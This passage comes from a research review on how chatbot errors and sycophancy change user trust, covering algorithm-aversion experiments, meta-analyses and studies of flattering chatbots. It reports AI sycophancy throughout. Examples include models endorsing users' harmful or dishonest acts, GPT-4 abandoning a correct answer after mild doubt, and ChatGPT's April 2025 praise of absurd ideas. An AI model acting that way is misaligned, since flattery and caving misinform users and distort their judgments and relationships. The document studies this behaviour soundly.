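Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for specialists in judgment and decision-making, to predict the result of the romance experiment. On average, they expected the human label to win by 14 points out of 100, but the algorithm label won by about 12.

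Another experiment used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues but did not show participants any past forecasts. Of the 206 people who chose between the algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of the 197 people who chose between the algorithm and themselves. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore people's attachment to their own opinions, which also leads them to discount advice from other people.

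People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's and still rely on it too little. In a further test, Logg and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had drawn on the estimates of 314 people. Participants would have been most accurate if they had fully adopted its advice, but they moved only about a third of the way towards it.

Experts relied on advice even less. Seventy US national security professionals gave little weight to any advice on four tasks, including geopolitical forecasts. When the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of 301 members of the public. Experts who ignore a chatbot after a publicized failure may therefore have already been ignoring it.

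The two groups largely agree about what happens before people see errors. They differ in emphasis because Dietvorst and colleagues studied what changes once people see a record of performance, while Logg and colleagues studied decisions made without such a record, such as a forecast whose outcome is years away.

### Averages across hundreds of results

Two meta-analyses published in 2025 each pool the results of many studies. Both express preferences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the responses. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Positive values mean people favored the AI, and negative values mean they favored the human.

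Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI (*d* = 0.27) when they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need for a personal approach. If either condition failed, they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50). Coders rated each task on both conditions. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales. They resist it for diagnosing skin cancer and recommending films because they want personal treatment, even though AI does both at least as well as people do.

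Individual studies vary widely around these averages. Without eight outliers, the average for tasks that favor AI was again 0.27. But the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* estimates that the middle 80% of such studies would have results between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find a preference for humans. The articles in the analysis date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT.

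Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analyzed 440 results from 76,142 participants over two decades. On average, they found a small aversion to AI (*d* = −0.21), which was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years. The aversion was stronger in areas such as transportation and public safety than in business and management.

Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to AI with a physical body, whereas Qin and colleagues found that preference for AI was stronger for robots than for software. Both teams concluded, however, that people have no fixed dislike of algorithms. Consistent with this, *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found that people evaluating answers to economic questions in an experiment did not systematically favor those from humans.

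These averages mostly measure how people compare AI with humans, and they don't isolate the effect of seeing an error. Trust could still fall sharply after a failure even though the average in recent studies is near zero, because people who start out willing to use a system have more trust to lose.

### Errors by generative AI

In the 2015 experiments, everyone who saw the model's forecasts saw it make mistakes. The experiments compared people who had seen an imperfect record with people who had seen no record, so the results cannot be used to determine how much each additional error matters.

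In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied the number of errors made by a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each of 577 US adults watched ten demonstrations and earned 10 cents each time they correctly predicted whether the tool would succeed. The tool failed in one, three or five of the ten. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for half the participants and on the most complex for the other half.

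Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, for which they would write the instructions themselves. They earned 50 cents for each successful diagram. For each diagram, a computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the chance is worth to you, because a higher bid risks overpaying and a lower one risks missing a good price. Participants saw how their own diagrams had turned out only at the end, so those results could not influence their bids.

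Mean bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Both decreases were statistically significant. Bids averaged $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance and did not grow with the number of errors. Anthis and colleagues had expected easy failures to lower bids more because they are more surprising.

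Easy failures did reduce people's general expectations of AI, such as whether it makes them more productive, slightly more than hard failures did. They also had a clear effect on bids among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. After five easy failures, those people bid about 9 cents less than people who follow AI at least weekly. Anthis and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs a new test, but it matters because a news story about an absurd chatbot reply can reach people who otherwise hear little about AI.

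### Aversion or reasonable learning?

Someone who sees a tool fail has learned something about it, so using it less may be the right response. The diagram experiment allows a rough check of this, which Anthis and colleagues did not make. If the chance of success is *p*, a chance to win 50 cents is worth 50*p* cents on average. The table compares the actual bids with what people would have bid if they had expected the success rate they had just seen.

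| Errors in ten demonstrations | Mean bid | Bid at the demonstrated success rate | Success rate implied by the mean bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 | 54% |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 | 48% |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 | 42% |

When the demonstrated success rate fell by 40 percentage points, the rate implied by people's bids fell by only 12. If anything, people reacted too little to the additional errors. But a small reaction is reasonable for someone who has already used AI tools. Under Bayes' rule, a person would react about this weakly if their earlier experience carried the same weight as 23 additional demonstrations.

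The bids were low at every error rate, and the shortfall was largest for the most reliable tool. Participants may have distrusted AI, disliked risk, or doubted their own ability to write good instructions. The experiment had no human helper for comparison, so it cannot show whether people would have forgiven a person more readily.

The evidence for real aversion is stronger in the airline task. Participants had to decide which forecaster was better, and an accurate record of both should have moved them towards the model. Those who had seen both records estimated their own average error at 8.3 ranks, which was almost exactly right. They estimated the model's at 6.5 ranks, although it was 4.4 in the forecasts they had just watched. The control group, which had seen neither record, came closer, estimating the model's error at 5.1. These are averages of widely scattered guesses, but they suggest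 that watching the model made people's beliefs about it less accurate.

The student task is less clear because the model's advantage was hard to see. At the accuracy rates from the paid rounds, the model would come within five percentiles of the correct answer in about 2.7 of 15 practice forecasts, and a participant in about 2.1. About a third of the people who saw both records did not see the model achieve a lower average error. Some of the large drop in that experiment may therefore be a reasonable response to a disappointing model. That would also help explain why the drop was smaller in the airline task, where the model was clearly more accurate. The two tasks also had different participants and pay rules, so this comparison is only suggestive.

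### How firm the finding is

The tutorials' recalculations show that the published figures follow from the data, but they involved no new participants. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger airline experiment as a direct replication of the smaller one because some similar studies they had run earlier had given weaker results. The replication succeeded, though the effect was smaller than in the student task.

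However, in a 1999 experiment cited by Logg and colleagues, people continued to favor a computer's advice after seeing it err. People would probably also stay with an algorithm that outperformed humans by a large enough margin, as Dietvorst and colleagues expect. In their 2015 experiments, human forecasters made between 13% and 97% more error than the model, but seeing the model err still made people less likely to choose it.

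Participants also had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none, whereas people who use a chatbot can take one suggestion and ignore the next, or rewrite an answer before using it.

### Letting people adjust the output

A later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), let some people adjust a model's forecasts instead of having to accept or reject them all. In its first experiment, 288 people predicted high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. The researchers told everyone that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept the forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model. The share rose to 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. Both of these groups made smaller errors and earned more than the group that could not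 change the forecasts.

People wanted some control but did not seem to need much. In a second experiment, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust it. The share was 71% when they could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, 71% by up to 5, and 68% by up to 2.

In these two experiments, participants learned the model's average error but did not see it make mistakes. In a third, 818 people made ten forecasts, either using the model's output unchanged or with freedom to adjust it, and learned how far off they had been. They then chose a method for ten more forecasts. In every group, over 80% chose to use the model in some form. Of those who had been able to adjust its forecasts, 30% chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. This suggests that letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts can protect their opinion of it after they see it err. But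 everyone could choose an adjustable version in the second round, so the experiment does not show how many would have abandoned the model without that option.

People like having control over forecasts whether they come from a person or an algorithm. In an additional experiment, letting people adjust forecasts raised the use of another person's forecasts from 21% to 41% and the use of an algorithm's from 46% to 69%, about the same effect.

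Limiting adjustments helped because people often made the forecasts worse. In the second round of the third experiment, people who could move each forecast by at most 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9, compared with 20.3 for those who could change forecasts freely. Both groups had chosen their methods, but Dietvorst and colleagues also found better results among everyone offered the limited version, whether or not they chose it.

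A chatbot user can push back without any such limit, and a sycophantic chatbot may change its answer to agree. In the forecasting experiments, the model's original number stayed on the screen while the participant changed it. GPT-4, however, replaced its correct answer when it switched from China to India as the country with the largest rice harvest after mild doubt. Users who gain confidence in a chatbot because they can influence its answers may be relying on their own opinion.

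### What carries over to flattery

In the experiments that tested reactions to error, people learned how well the machine had performed. Some forecasting studies showed each forecast beside the true result, others gave an average error, and the diagram study showed whether each drawing had succeeded. People seldom get this kind of feedback when a chatbot flatters them. Someone whose business plan a chatbot has praised may not learn for years whether the plan was good, and if it fails, they can blame the economy rather than the chatbot's advice. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be much more willing to use algorithms when they don't see the algorithms' errors. On that reasoning, a user can receive flattering advice many times without losing trust in the chatbot, and may keep the initial preference for algorithms that Logg and colleagues measured.

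Publicity can make errors visible, and people who read about ChatGPT's praise for an absurd business idea in April 2025 could recognize the mistake at once. But the replies they saw on social media were not a fair sample, because other people had posted them for being ridiculous. Participants in the diagram study saw ten demonstrations and then a summary of the error rate, whereas social media users had no comparable way to estimate how often ChatGPT flattered people or gave good advice.

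Reading about an algorithm's error rate, without seeing it make a mistake, may be enough to put people off. In the first experiment on adjustable forecasts, participants read that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles, and just 32% accepted it unchanged. In the earlier student task, 65% of people with no information about the model's performance chose it. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed and everyone in the later experiment was told the error rate.

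When a chatbot has merely agreed with a user, rejecting its advice leaves the user's answer unchanged. In the forecasting experiments, by contrast, people who rejected the model's forecast used their own, which was different and usually worse.

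## How flattery itself changes trust in a chatbot

Flattery misleads people by giving them something they want, such as support in an argument or praise for an essay, so they have little reason to look for the error. The bad predictions in the forecasting experiments had no such appeal.

People who sense that something is wrong with a chatbot's answers may blame themselves. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), by Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, novices worked on machine-learning problems with a more sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one, and they mostly failed to notice how sycophancy affected the answers. One participant thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions. Another blamed its lack of alternative ideas on not having asked open-ended questions. A chatbot can also lose a user's trust by correctly disagreeing with them.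 When the less sycophantic chatbot contradicted a third participant's mistaken theory, the participant kept the theory and rated the chatbot as unreliable.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots side with their users and how this affects people. Their *Science* paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, covers 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

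The models answered 3,027 requests for advice and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was at fault. The vote had gone against the poster every time. The models also responded to 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. On average, they endorsed the user's behavior in 51% of the Reddit conflicts and 47% of the harmful or dishonest acts.

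The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which almost certainly means 49 percentage points. Its charts show differences from the human rate, and for the Reddit posts that rate is zero, so the difference can't be a relative increase. On requests for advice, human answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the chart puts the models 48% higher. The models' rate was therefore about 87%, rather than the 58% that a relative increase would give.

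These rates leave out answers that took no clear side. For a typical model, only about 885 of the 3,027 answers to requests for advice counted, so the 87% does not mean chatbots approve of nearly everything people ask them about.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, they discussed a real past conflict of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed people's answers on seven-point scales.

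| Experiment | Participants | Sense of being in the right | Willingness to make amends | Trust in its ability | Trust in its integrity | Intention to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.47 | +0.61 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.68 | +0.68 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.43 | +0.45 | +0.61 |

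All these effects were statistically significant. In the live chat, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. The gains in trust were smaller, at 6 to 9% in the first and third experiments. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, about 75% apologized or admitted fault after the disapproving replies, compared with 50% after the sycophantic ones.

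In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI wrote all the replies. Participants who thought an AI had written the reply rated its integrity about one point lower and its ability about half a point lower than those who thought a person had. But sycophantic replies changed both groups' views of the conflict by about the same amount. If the same holds after a publicized failure, people could trust chatbots less and still be swayed by their replies about who was right in a conflict.

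Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, which suggests that it influences people most when they don't recognize it.

Each participant had only one brief interaction, so the experiments cannot show whether trust would last through months of use. Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University, who was not involved in the research, has found that sycophancy tends to worsen the longer people use a model, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

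### Trust gained by agreeing or lost by objecting

Cheng and colleagues compared approving chatbot replies with disapproving ones. They did not include a neutral version, partly because participants often read neutral replies as approval. The difference in trust could therefore mean that people trust a chatbot more for siding with them or less for criticizing them.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one put accuracy ahead of agreement, one was gently supportive, and one agreed with users even at the expense of the facts. In an automated test, a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version still had the right answer at the end on 82% of questions, the default version on 60%, and the most sycophantic version on 9%.

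The researchers then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.73 for the accuracy-first version and 4.26 for the default, a gap of 0.52 points after statistical adjustments. People also rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying, even though it was instructed to stay respectful.

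Neither sycophantic version differed significantly from the default in trust, respect or satisfaction. But the study had about 50 people per version, so it could have missed modest differences. The topics were also matters of opinion, which gave participants little chance to catch a factual error. Naveed and Fain changed agreement and tone together, so people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone more than its disagreement.

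Conlon and Schwardmann tested the appeal of extra sycophancy with far more people in their experiment on decisions. Participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales after each chat, and the more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment. Participants could also choose whether to keep the same chatbot for a later decision, and a few had their choice carried out. About 65% chose to keep it. Extra sycophancy lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

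These results suggest that ordinary chatbots already agree about as much as most users want. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models, and every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. A developer might lose users' trust by making its chatbot more critical, as happened with the accuracy-first version, and might gain nothing by making it more flattering.

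People can also enjoy a chatbot's support without finding it useful. In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right* (2026), by Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 31 people discussed three moral dilemmas with an AI. Sycophantic replies made them more confident and less open-minded. They felt supported but found the conversations unproductive. Neutral replies were uncomfortable at first but led to more flexible thinking. A rating taken straight after a chat may depend on whether the question makes people think of how supported they felt or how productive the chat was.

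### Praise, agreement and seeming sincere

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) separated the effects of stance adaptation and praise. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. For half the participants, the chatbot moved to their side after they gave an opinion; for the others, it kept presenting both benefits and risks. Within each half, the chatbot was either warm and full of compliments or neutral and professional.

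Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed by saying whether its messages felt artificial, insincere or designed to please. Higher scores on this seven-point scale mean the chatbot seemed more authentic.

| Tone | Moved to the user's side | Kept a balanced view |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Changing sides to agree with the user made the chatbot seem less authentic when it also praised the user, but more authentic when its tone was neutral. One man whose chatbot both praised and agreed with him compared it to a "yes man", and 26 people in that group expressed similar suspicion. Another man, whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone, thought it did so because he had made "good points", not because it was programmed to agree.

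The paper's abstract reports that praise combined with stance adaptation reduced trust, but the evidence is indirect. Sun and Wang used mediation analysis to estimate how stance and tone changed perceived authenticity, and how authenticity in turn related to trust. For trust in the chatbot's competence, the effect of stance adaptation through authenticity was 0.16 points lower with praise than without it. If that difference is divided in proportion to the authenticity scores, stance adaptation lowered trust through this path by roughly 0.09 points with praise and raised it by roughly 0.07 without it.

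Other effects in the same experiment favored the flattering chatbot. People felt less irritated and resistant when the chatbot came to agree with them, which was associated with 0.25 points more trust in its competence. Praise made the chatbot feel more like a social presence, which was associated with 0.16 points more. Sun and Wang estimated these effects separately, so we can't add them together. But each is larger than the estimated loss from seeming insincere, so a chatbot that praises and agrees may still have gained trust overall.

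The authenticity result is also statistically fragile. The contrast between the two tones was significant (*p* = 0.033), but it explained only about 2% of the variation left after accounting for other factors. Based on the published standard errors, neither the drop with praise nor the rise without it would be significant alone. The reported average authenticity score for all participants (4.25) is higher than all four group averages, which is hard to explain.

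Participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for qualities such as warmth and friendliness and the neutral one 4.81. The paper reports this gap as significant, but it is about the size of its standard error. The neutral chatbot was also more formal, which could have caused some of the effect attributed to the absence of praise.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in their first experiment, which varied the tone of replies. Their estimates imply that a sycophantic reply raised trust in the AI's integrity by about 0.6 points in a machine-like tone but by almost nothing in a warm, human-like one. This contrast only just reached significance, but it came from a larger sample and a different topic. Tone did not significantly affect how much sycophancy changed people's view of the conflict or their willingness to make amends. Warmth may have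 made the flattering chatbot seem less honest without making its advice less influential.

People who read other people's chats also react differently to agreement than to obvious eagerness to please. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) showed two groups of almost 300 people a conversation between a user and a chatbot instructed either to flatter or to challenge. Readers' ratings fell into three clusters. Uncritical agreement had almost no correlation with trust (−0.01 and 0.02 in the two groups). Obsequiousness, which covers excessive flattery and eagerness to please, correlated with lower trust (−0.26 and −0.34), and excitement about the conversation correlated with higher trust (0.24 and 0.25).

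These correlations are modest and do not show cause and effect, because people who already distrusted a chatbot may have been quicker to see it as ingratiating. Still, they suggest readers can trust a chatbot that never disagrees, as long as it doesn't seem to be trying to win someone over.

### Blatant agreement on questions of fact

*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), an early experiment, found that extreme sycophancy reduced trust. One hundred people answered three factual questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. Half used standard ChatGPT and half used a version instructed to agree with whatever answer they gave. Everyone had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could ignore it on the other two. Of the 50 people using standard ChatGPT, 47 consulted it and followed its answer on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 using the sycophantic version.

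Carro told half the participants in each group the correct answer after each question. Among users of the sycophantic version, stated trust in language models fell significantly only for those told the correct answers. This fits the studies of algorithmic error, in which trust fell after people saw a machine's mistakes.

Among participants who never learned the correct answers, 16 used the sycophantic chatbot and followed it throughout. Fifteen of them said its responses were not reliable or accurate, and 12 said this was because it agreed with them. They could follow it without trusting it because its answers matched their own. Counting how often people follow a sycophantic chatbot can therefore overstate their trust in it.

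Many users treated the sycophancy as specific to the version they had been given. Of those who used that version, 38% said they would go on using language models under different conditions, such as with standard ChatGPT or with different instructions. They distrusted a particular setup, which is more useful than distrusting all chatbots. However, they knew they were using a custom version, which gave them an obvious explanation for the sycophancy that users of an ordinary chatbot would not have.

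The experiment used a chatbot far more sycophantic than normal. Carro excluded 70 other participants because they had not followed instructions or because the sycophantic version had malfunctioned and given accurate answers. The sycophantic version was less accurate than standard ChatGPT, so the experiment cannot separate dislike of flattery from dislike of wrong answers.

### Sycophantic advice that moderates decisions

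Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy made people more sure of their side, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that ordinary, mildly sycophantic advice moved people away from their initial leanings on average. This happened in 25 of the 30 kinds of decision studied, although many of the individual estimates were too uncertain to rely on. Of the 249 specialist researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had instead predicted that sycophantic advice would push people with opposite leanings further apart.

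The two studies are easier to reconcile than they first appear because they used different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared chatbot users with people who received no advice. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that approved with one that disapproved, so their results cannot show whether talking to a typical chatbot leaves people more convinced than talking to nobody. Both studies found that the more sycophantic of two chatbots leaves people closer to their original views.

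The advice also differed in content. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot often raised considerations against the participant's leaning, so people heard reasons they may have missed. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the sycophantic replies were less likely than the critical ones to mention the other person's point of view. People probably also cared less about a tax estimate or dividing a few dollars with a stranger than about a quarrel of their own. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy could do more harm when a decision involves someone's identity, as in politics or personal conflict.

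The more sycophantic chatbot moved people less far from their initial leanings. Some researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought obvious sycophancy would make people suspicious enough to reconsider. Any suspicion the chatbot aroused was too weak to reverse its influence.

Flattering language also seemed to matter less than the chatbot's arguments. The share of arguments that supported the user best predicted how far people stayed with their initial leaning, and flattery was the weakest predictor. People did not seem to need flattery to accept criticism either, since supportive arguments did not make opposing ones more effective. These patterns are correlational, because what a chatbot says depends partly on what the user has told it.

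### Compliments that work after people see through them

Marketing research gives reason to doubt that noticing flattery is enough to protect people from it, and therefore that publicity is a good remedy. In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta studied how people respond to compliments from a business that plainly wants their money. According to HKUST, the Hong Kong university where they did the research, 55 students in one experiment read a blatantly flattering leaflet from an invented department store. The researchers measured the students' instant and more considered reactions, and asked about the store again three days later.

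Chan and Sengupta distinguish explicit attitudes, which people form deliberately, from implicit attitudes, which arise automatically. Readers who recognize flattery discount it, so their explicit attitude to the store becomes less favorable. But they still enjoy the compliment, which leaves them with a favorable implicit attitude. According to the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, the implicit attitude had more influence on what people did later. A summary from HKUST (2010) adds that it lasted longer.

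If the same happens with chatbots, surveys could exaggerate how much people have turned against a flattering one. A user might sincerely say that ChatGPT's compliments mean nothing and still go to it first for an opinion on a draft. But liking a shop is different from believing its advice, and a leaflet cannot answer questions or make mistakes. People may also judge a shop's motives more harshly than a chatbot's because, as Ryu and colleagues point out, human flattery is intentional and self-interested, while chatbot flattery is a by-product of training.

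### Whether noticing makes the difference

Flattery may lower trust in a chatbot when people notice it and raise trust when they don't, which would reconcile these findings. This is an inference, since none of the experiments on chatbots randomly varied whether people noticed the flattery.

Several results are consistent with the idea that flattery lowers trust when people notice it. Carro's participants could hardly miss that the chatbot agreed with everything, and they used it less. Sun and Wang's participants complained of a "yes man" when agreement came with praise, but when the tone was neutral, some felt they had earned the agreement. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants who trusted the sycophantic chatbot often called it objective, which suggests they didn't think it was flattering them.

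Other results fit less well. Naveed and Fain instructed their most sycophantic version to agree even against the facts, but people did not trust it significantly less than the default. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, more than doubling the chatbot's bias towards supportive arguments barely changed how much people liked it. Perhaps few participants noticed the difference in either study, but neither shows this.

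Some users notice a chatbot's flattery and still want it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzed what ChatGPT users wrote about its sycophancy. Serious concerns, such as the risk of validating harmful thoughts, appeared in about 9.5% of the discussions. Trust problems appeared in only 1.3%, though many people may have distrusted ChatGPT without writing about it. Some users welcomed the behavior and compared it to a technique therapists use.

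The results may also differ because the studies used different types of questions. Carro asked about facts, where a chatbot that repeats the user's guess is useless. Cheng and colleagues asked about personal conflicts, where people may want support as much as information. Agreement could lower trust in the first case and raise it in the second, even if people noticed it equally often. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would have to vary the type of question separately from how noticeable the flattery is.

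The evidence better fits a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which flattery raises trust less when people notice it, and lowers trust below its starting point mainly when the flattery is crude or the answers are visibly wrong. ChatGPT's replies in April 2025 were often both crudely flattering and visibly wrong, so people who saw the screenshots had good reason to trust it less. But the flattery they learned to recognize was mostly extravagant praise.

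Praise appears to be the less harmful part of sycophancy. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a warmer tone did not make sycophantic replies more persuasive, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, flattering language was the weakest predictor of people's choices. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, the chatbot's choice of examples seemed to mislead people more than its compliments did. Publicity about excessive praise may therefore teach people to spot the less harmful kind of sycophancy. Someone who has learned to distrust words like "brilliant" and "genius" could still accept a neutrally worded reply in which the chatbot has dropped its objection without saying so.

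Readers of screenshots also see the flattery from outside. The excrement-on-a-stick business isn't theirs, so they get no pleasure from hearing it praised. *Observing flattery*, a later paper by Chan and Sengupta, argues that onlookers who judge a compliment to be sincere may approve of it on reflection, but that they also spontaneously compare themselves with the person receiving it. The recipient makes no such comparison. Someone who laughed at ChatGPT's praise for a stranger's idea could therefore react quite differently when it praises their own.

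## What news of a failure does to public trust

A person who encounters a fault in a chatbot can weigh it against everything else the chatbot has told them. Someone who only reads about the fault sees examples chosen by journalists and other users, which are often the worst ones. But news can also reveal problems that a user would not discover alone. Someone whose essay ChatGPT praised in April 2025 could not tell from the compliment that it was praising terrible essays too. They could learn this from a news report, along with the fact that OpenAI had admitted the fault.

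News of a failure also reaches people who have never used the product, and they may draw conclusions about other products the coverage doesn't mention. Most of the experiments on error and flattery did not test either effect, because participants judged the system whose answers they had seen.

### From one algorithm to another

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered experiments, with 3,724 people, on how people respond to news of failures in government, where officials use algorithms to calculate benefits and look for fraud. Algorithmic transference means inferring the quality of other AI systems from one system's failure. Participants generalized more from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms than from one person's failure to other people.

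In one experiment, 205 people read a news article about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. The state had recalculated her home care hours and cut them from 56 a week to 32 without explanation. Half read that an algorithm had done the recalculation, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely it was that an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky would get the calculations wrong, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

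The result was similar in a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans, who read about errors in British welfare payments and then judged either an algorithm (4.81) or a person (4.30) in Arkansas. It was also similar among 202 people who had trained or worked in computing and high technology (5.30 for the algorithm and 4.78 for the person). In another experiment, people who scored well on a 16-question test about AI generalized from the algorithm's failure as much as everyone else.

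In four experiments that used real news articles, the difference was about half a point. It was a full point in one of the experiments that used a short summary. The summary said only that most of the algorithm's or person's decisions had been wrong. Readers of an article about one woman's care may be more likely to think her case was unusual.

Longoni and colleagues attribute transference to a belief that algorithms are much alike. In an experiment, 502 participants rated how similar either the algorithms or the people doing this kind of work are to one another. The average rating was 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for people. Perceived similarity statistically accounted for 0.48 points of the 0.67-point difference in expected failure, and the remainder could be due to chance.

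Another experiment with 403 people tested this explanation by changing the belief. Some participants read that states hire different contractors, so their algorithms "share very few similarities".

| What participants read | Expected failure of another algorithm | Expected failure of another person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about variety | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| That the algorithms differ greatly | 4.64 | 4.45 |

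The statement cut the difference between algorithms and people from 0.89 points to 0.19, which was no longer statistically significant. But reading it was close to being told that a failure in one state was poor evidence about another. People evidently accept this reasoning when someone gives it to them. They might be less persuaded by a rival company that only insists its chatbot is different.

Human oversight had a similar effect. Among 304 people who read about a failure by an algorithm or a person, the expected failure of another algorithm was 5.39 if it made the final decision and 4.30 if it only assisted a person who did. A chatbot's user also makes the final decision, so readers might worry less about a chatbot than about an algorithm that allocates benefits. That would be a mistake with sycophancy, because the user is poorly placed to notice it.

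An important weakness of the experiments is that every participant read about a failure. Without a group that had read no such story, Longoni and colleagues could not measure how much the news lowered people's opinion of algorithms. Participants may already have expected algorithms to do worse than people. The experiment on variety makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because most of the difference disappeared when people believed that the algorithms had little in common.

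The same problem affects the findings on behavior. In a representative sample of 299 people, those who had read about a failed algorithm were less willing to apply for disability benefits if an algorithm calculated them. On a scale from 1 (likely to apply) to 7 (unlikely), they averaged 3.15, compared with 2.63 for people who had read about a human failure and would deal with a human. The gap was wider among 201 parents and expectant parents asked about family benefits, at 3.97 against 2.93. Some of this reluctance may be a dislike of algorithmic decisions unrelated to the news. Participants also only stated their intentions and did not apply for anything.

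### Blaming the algorithm or the company

A journalist can describe the events of April 2025 as the failure of an AI system or of a company. Longoni and colleagues compared such descriptions in an experiment in which 299 people read about miscalculated unemployment benefits. Participants expected failure more from another algorithm after an algorithm's error (5.14) than from another person after a person's error (4.46) or another brand after a brand's error (4.21). Those who read about the brand mostly assumed that people had made the decisions.

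By OpenAI's own account, the company released the April 2025 update after some testers had said that it felt wrong. If the result carries over to chatbots, readers who learn about that human decision should generalize the failure less to other companies' chatbots than readers who learn only that an AI flattered people. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Earlier research that Longoni and colleagues cite found that people judge a brand less harshly when an algorithm caused the harm than when a person did. A company that blames its algorithm might therefore protect its own reputation while damaging trust in its competitors' products.

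Government benefits differ from chatbots in ways that could change the result. An applicant usually cannot choose who calculates a payment, whereas a ChatGPT user can try another chatbot the same day. The errors in the experiments were also clear-cut, and Longoni and colleagues leave open what happens when it is unclear whether a decision was wrong. With sycophancy it is often unclear, because people can disagree about how much praise an essay deserves.

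### Failures that look absurd

The replies that spread in April 2025 included mistakes that few adults would make, such as calling a business that sells excrement on a stick "genius". People draw broad conclusions from such failures. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge AI as they would judge a human, and so assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. They call this human projection.

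The assumption is sensible for judging humans. If a competent person fails 1% of easy questions and an incompetent one fails 20%, a single failure on an easy question multiplies the odds that someone is incompetent by 20. If the two fail 40% and 70% of hard questions, a failure on a hard question multiplies the odds by only 1.75. But the questions an AI system fails may not be the ones humans find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed a business-school exam but could not count the letter *r* in "strawberry". If a good system fails 10% of questions of any kind and a poor one fails 30%, each failure multiplies the odds that the system is poor by 3, regardless of how easy people find the question.

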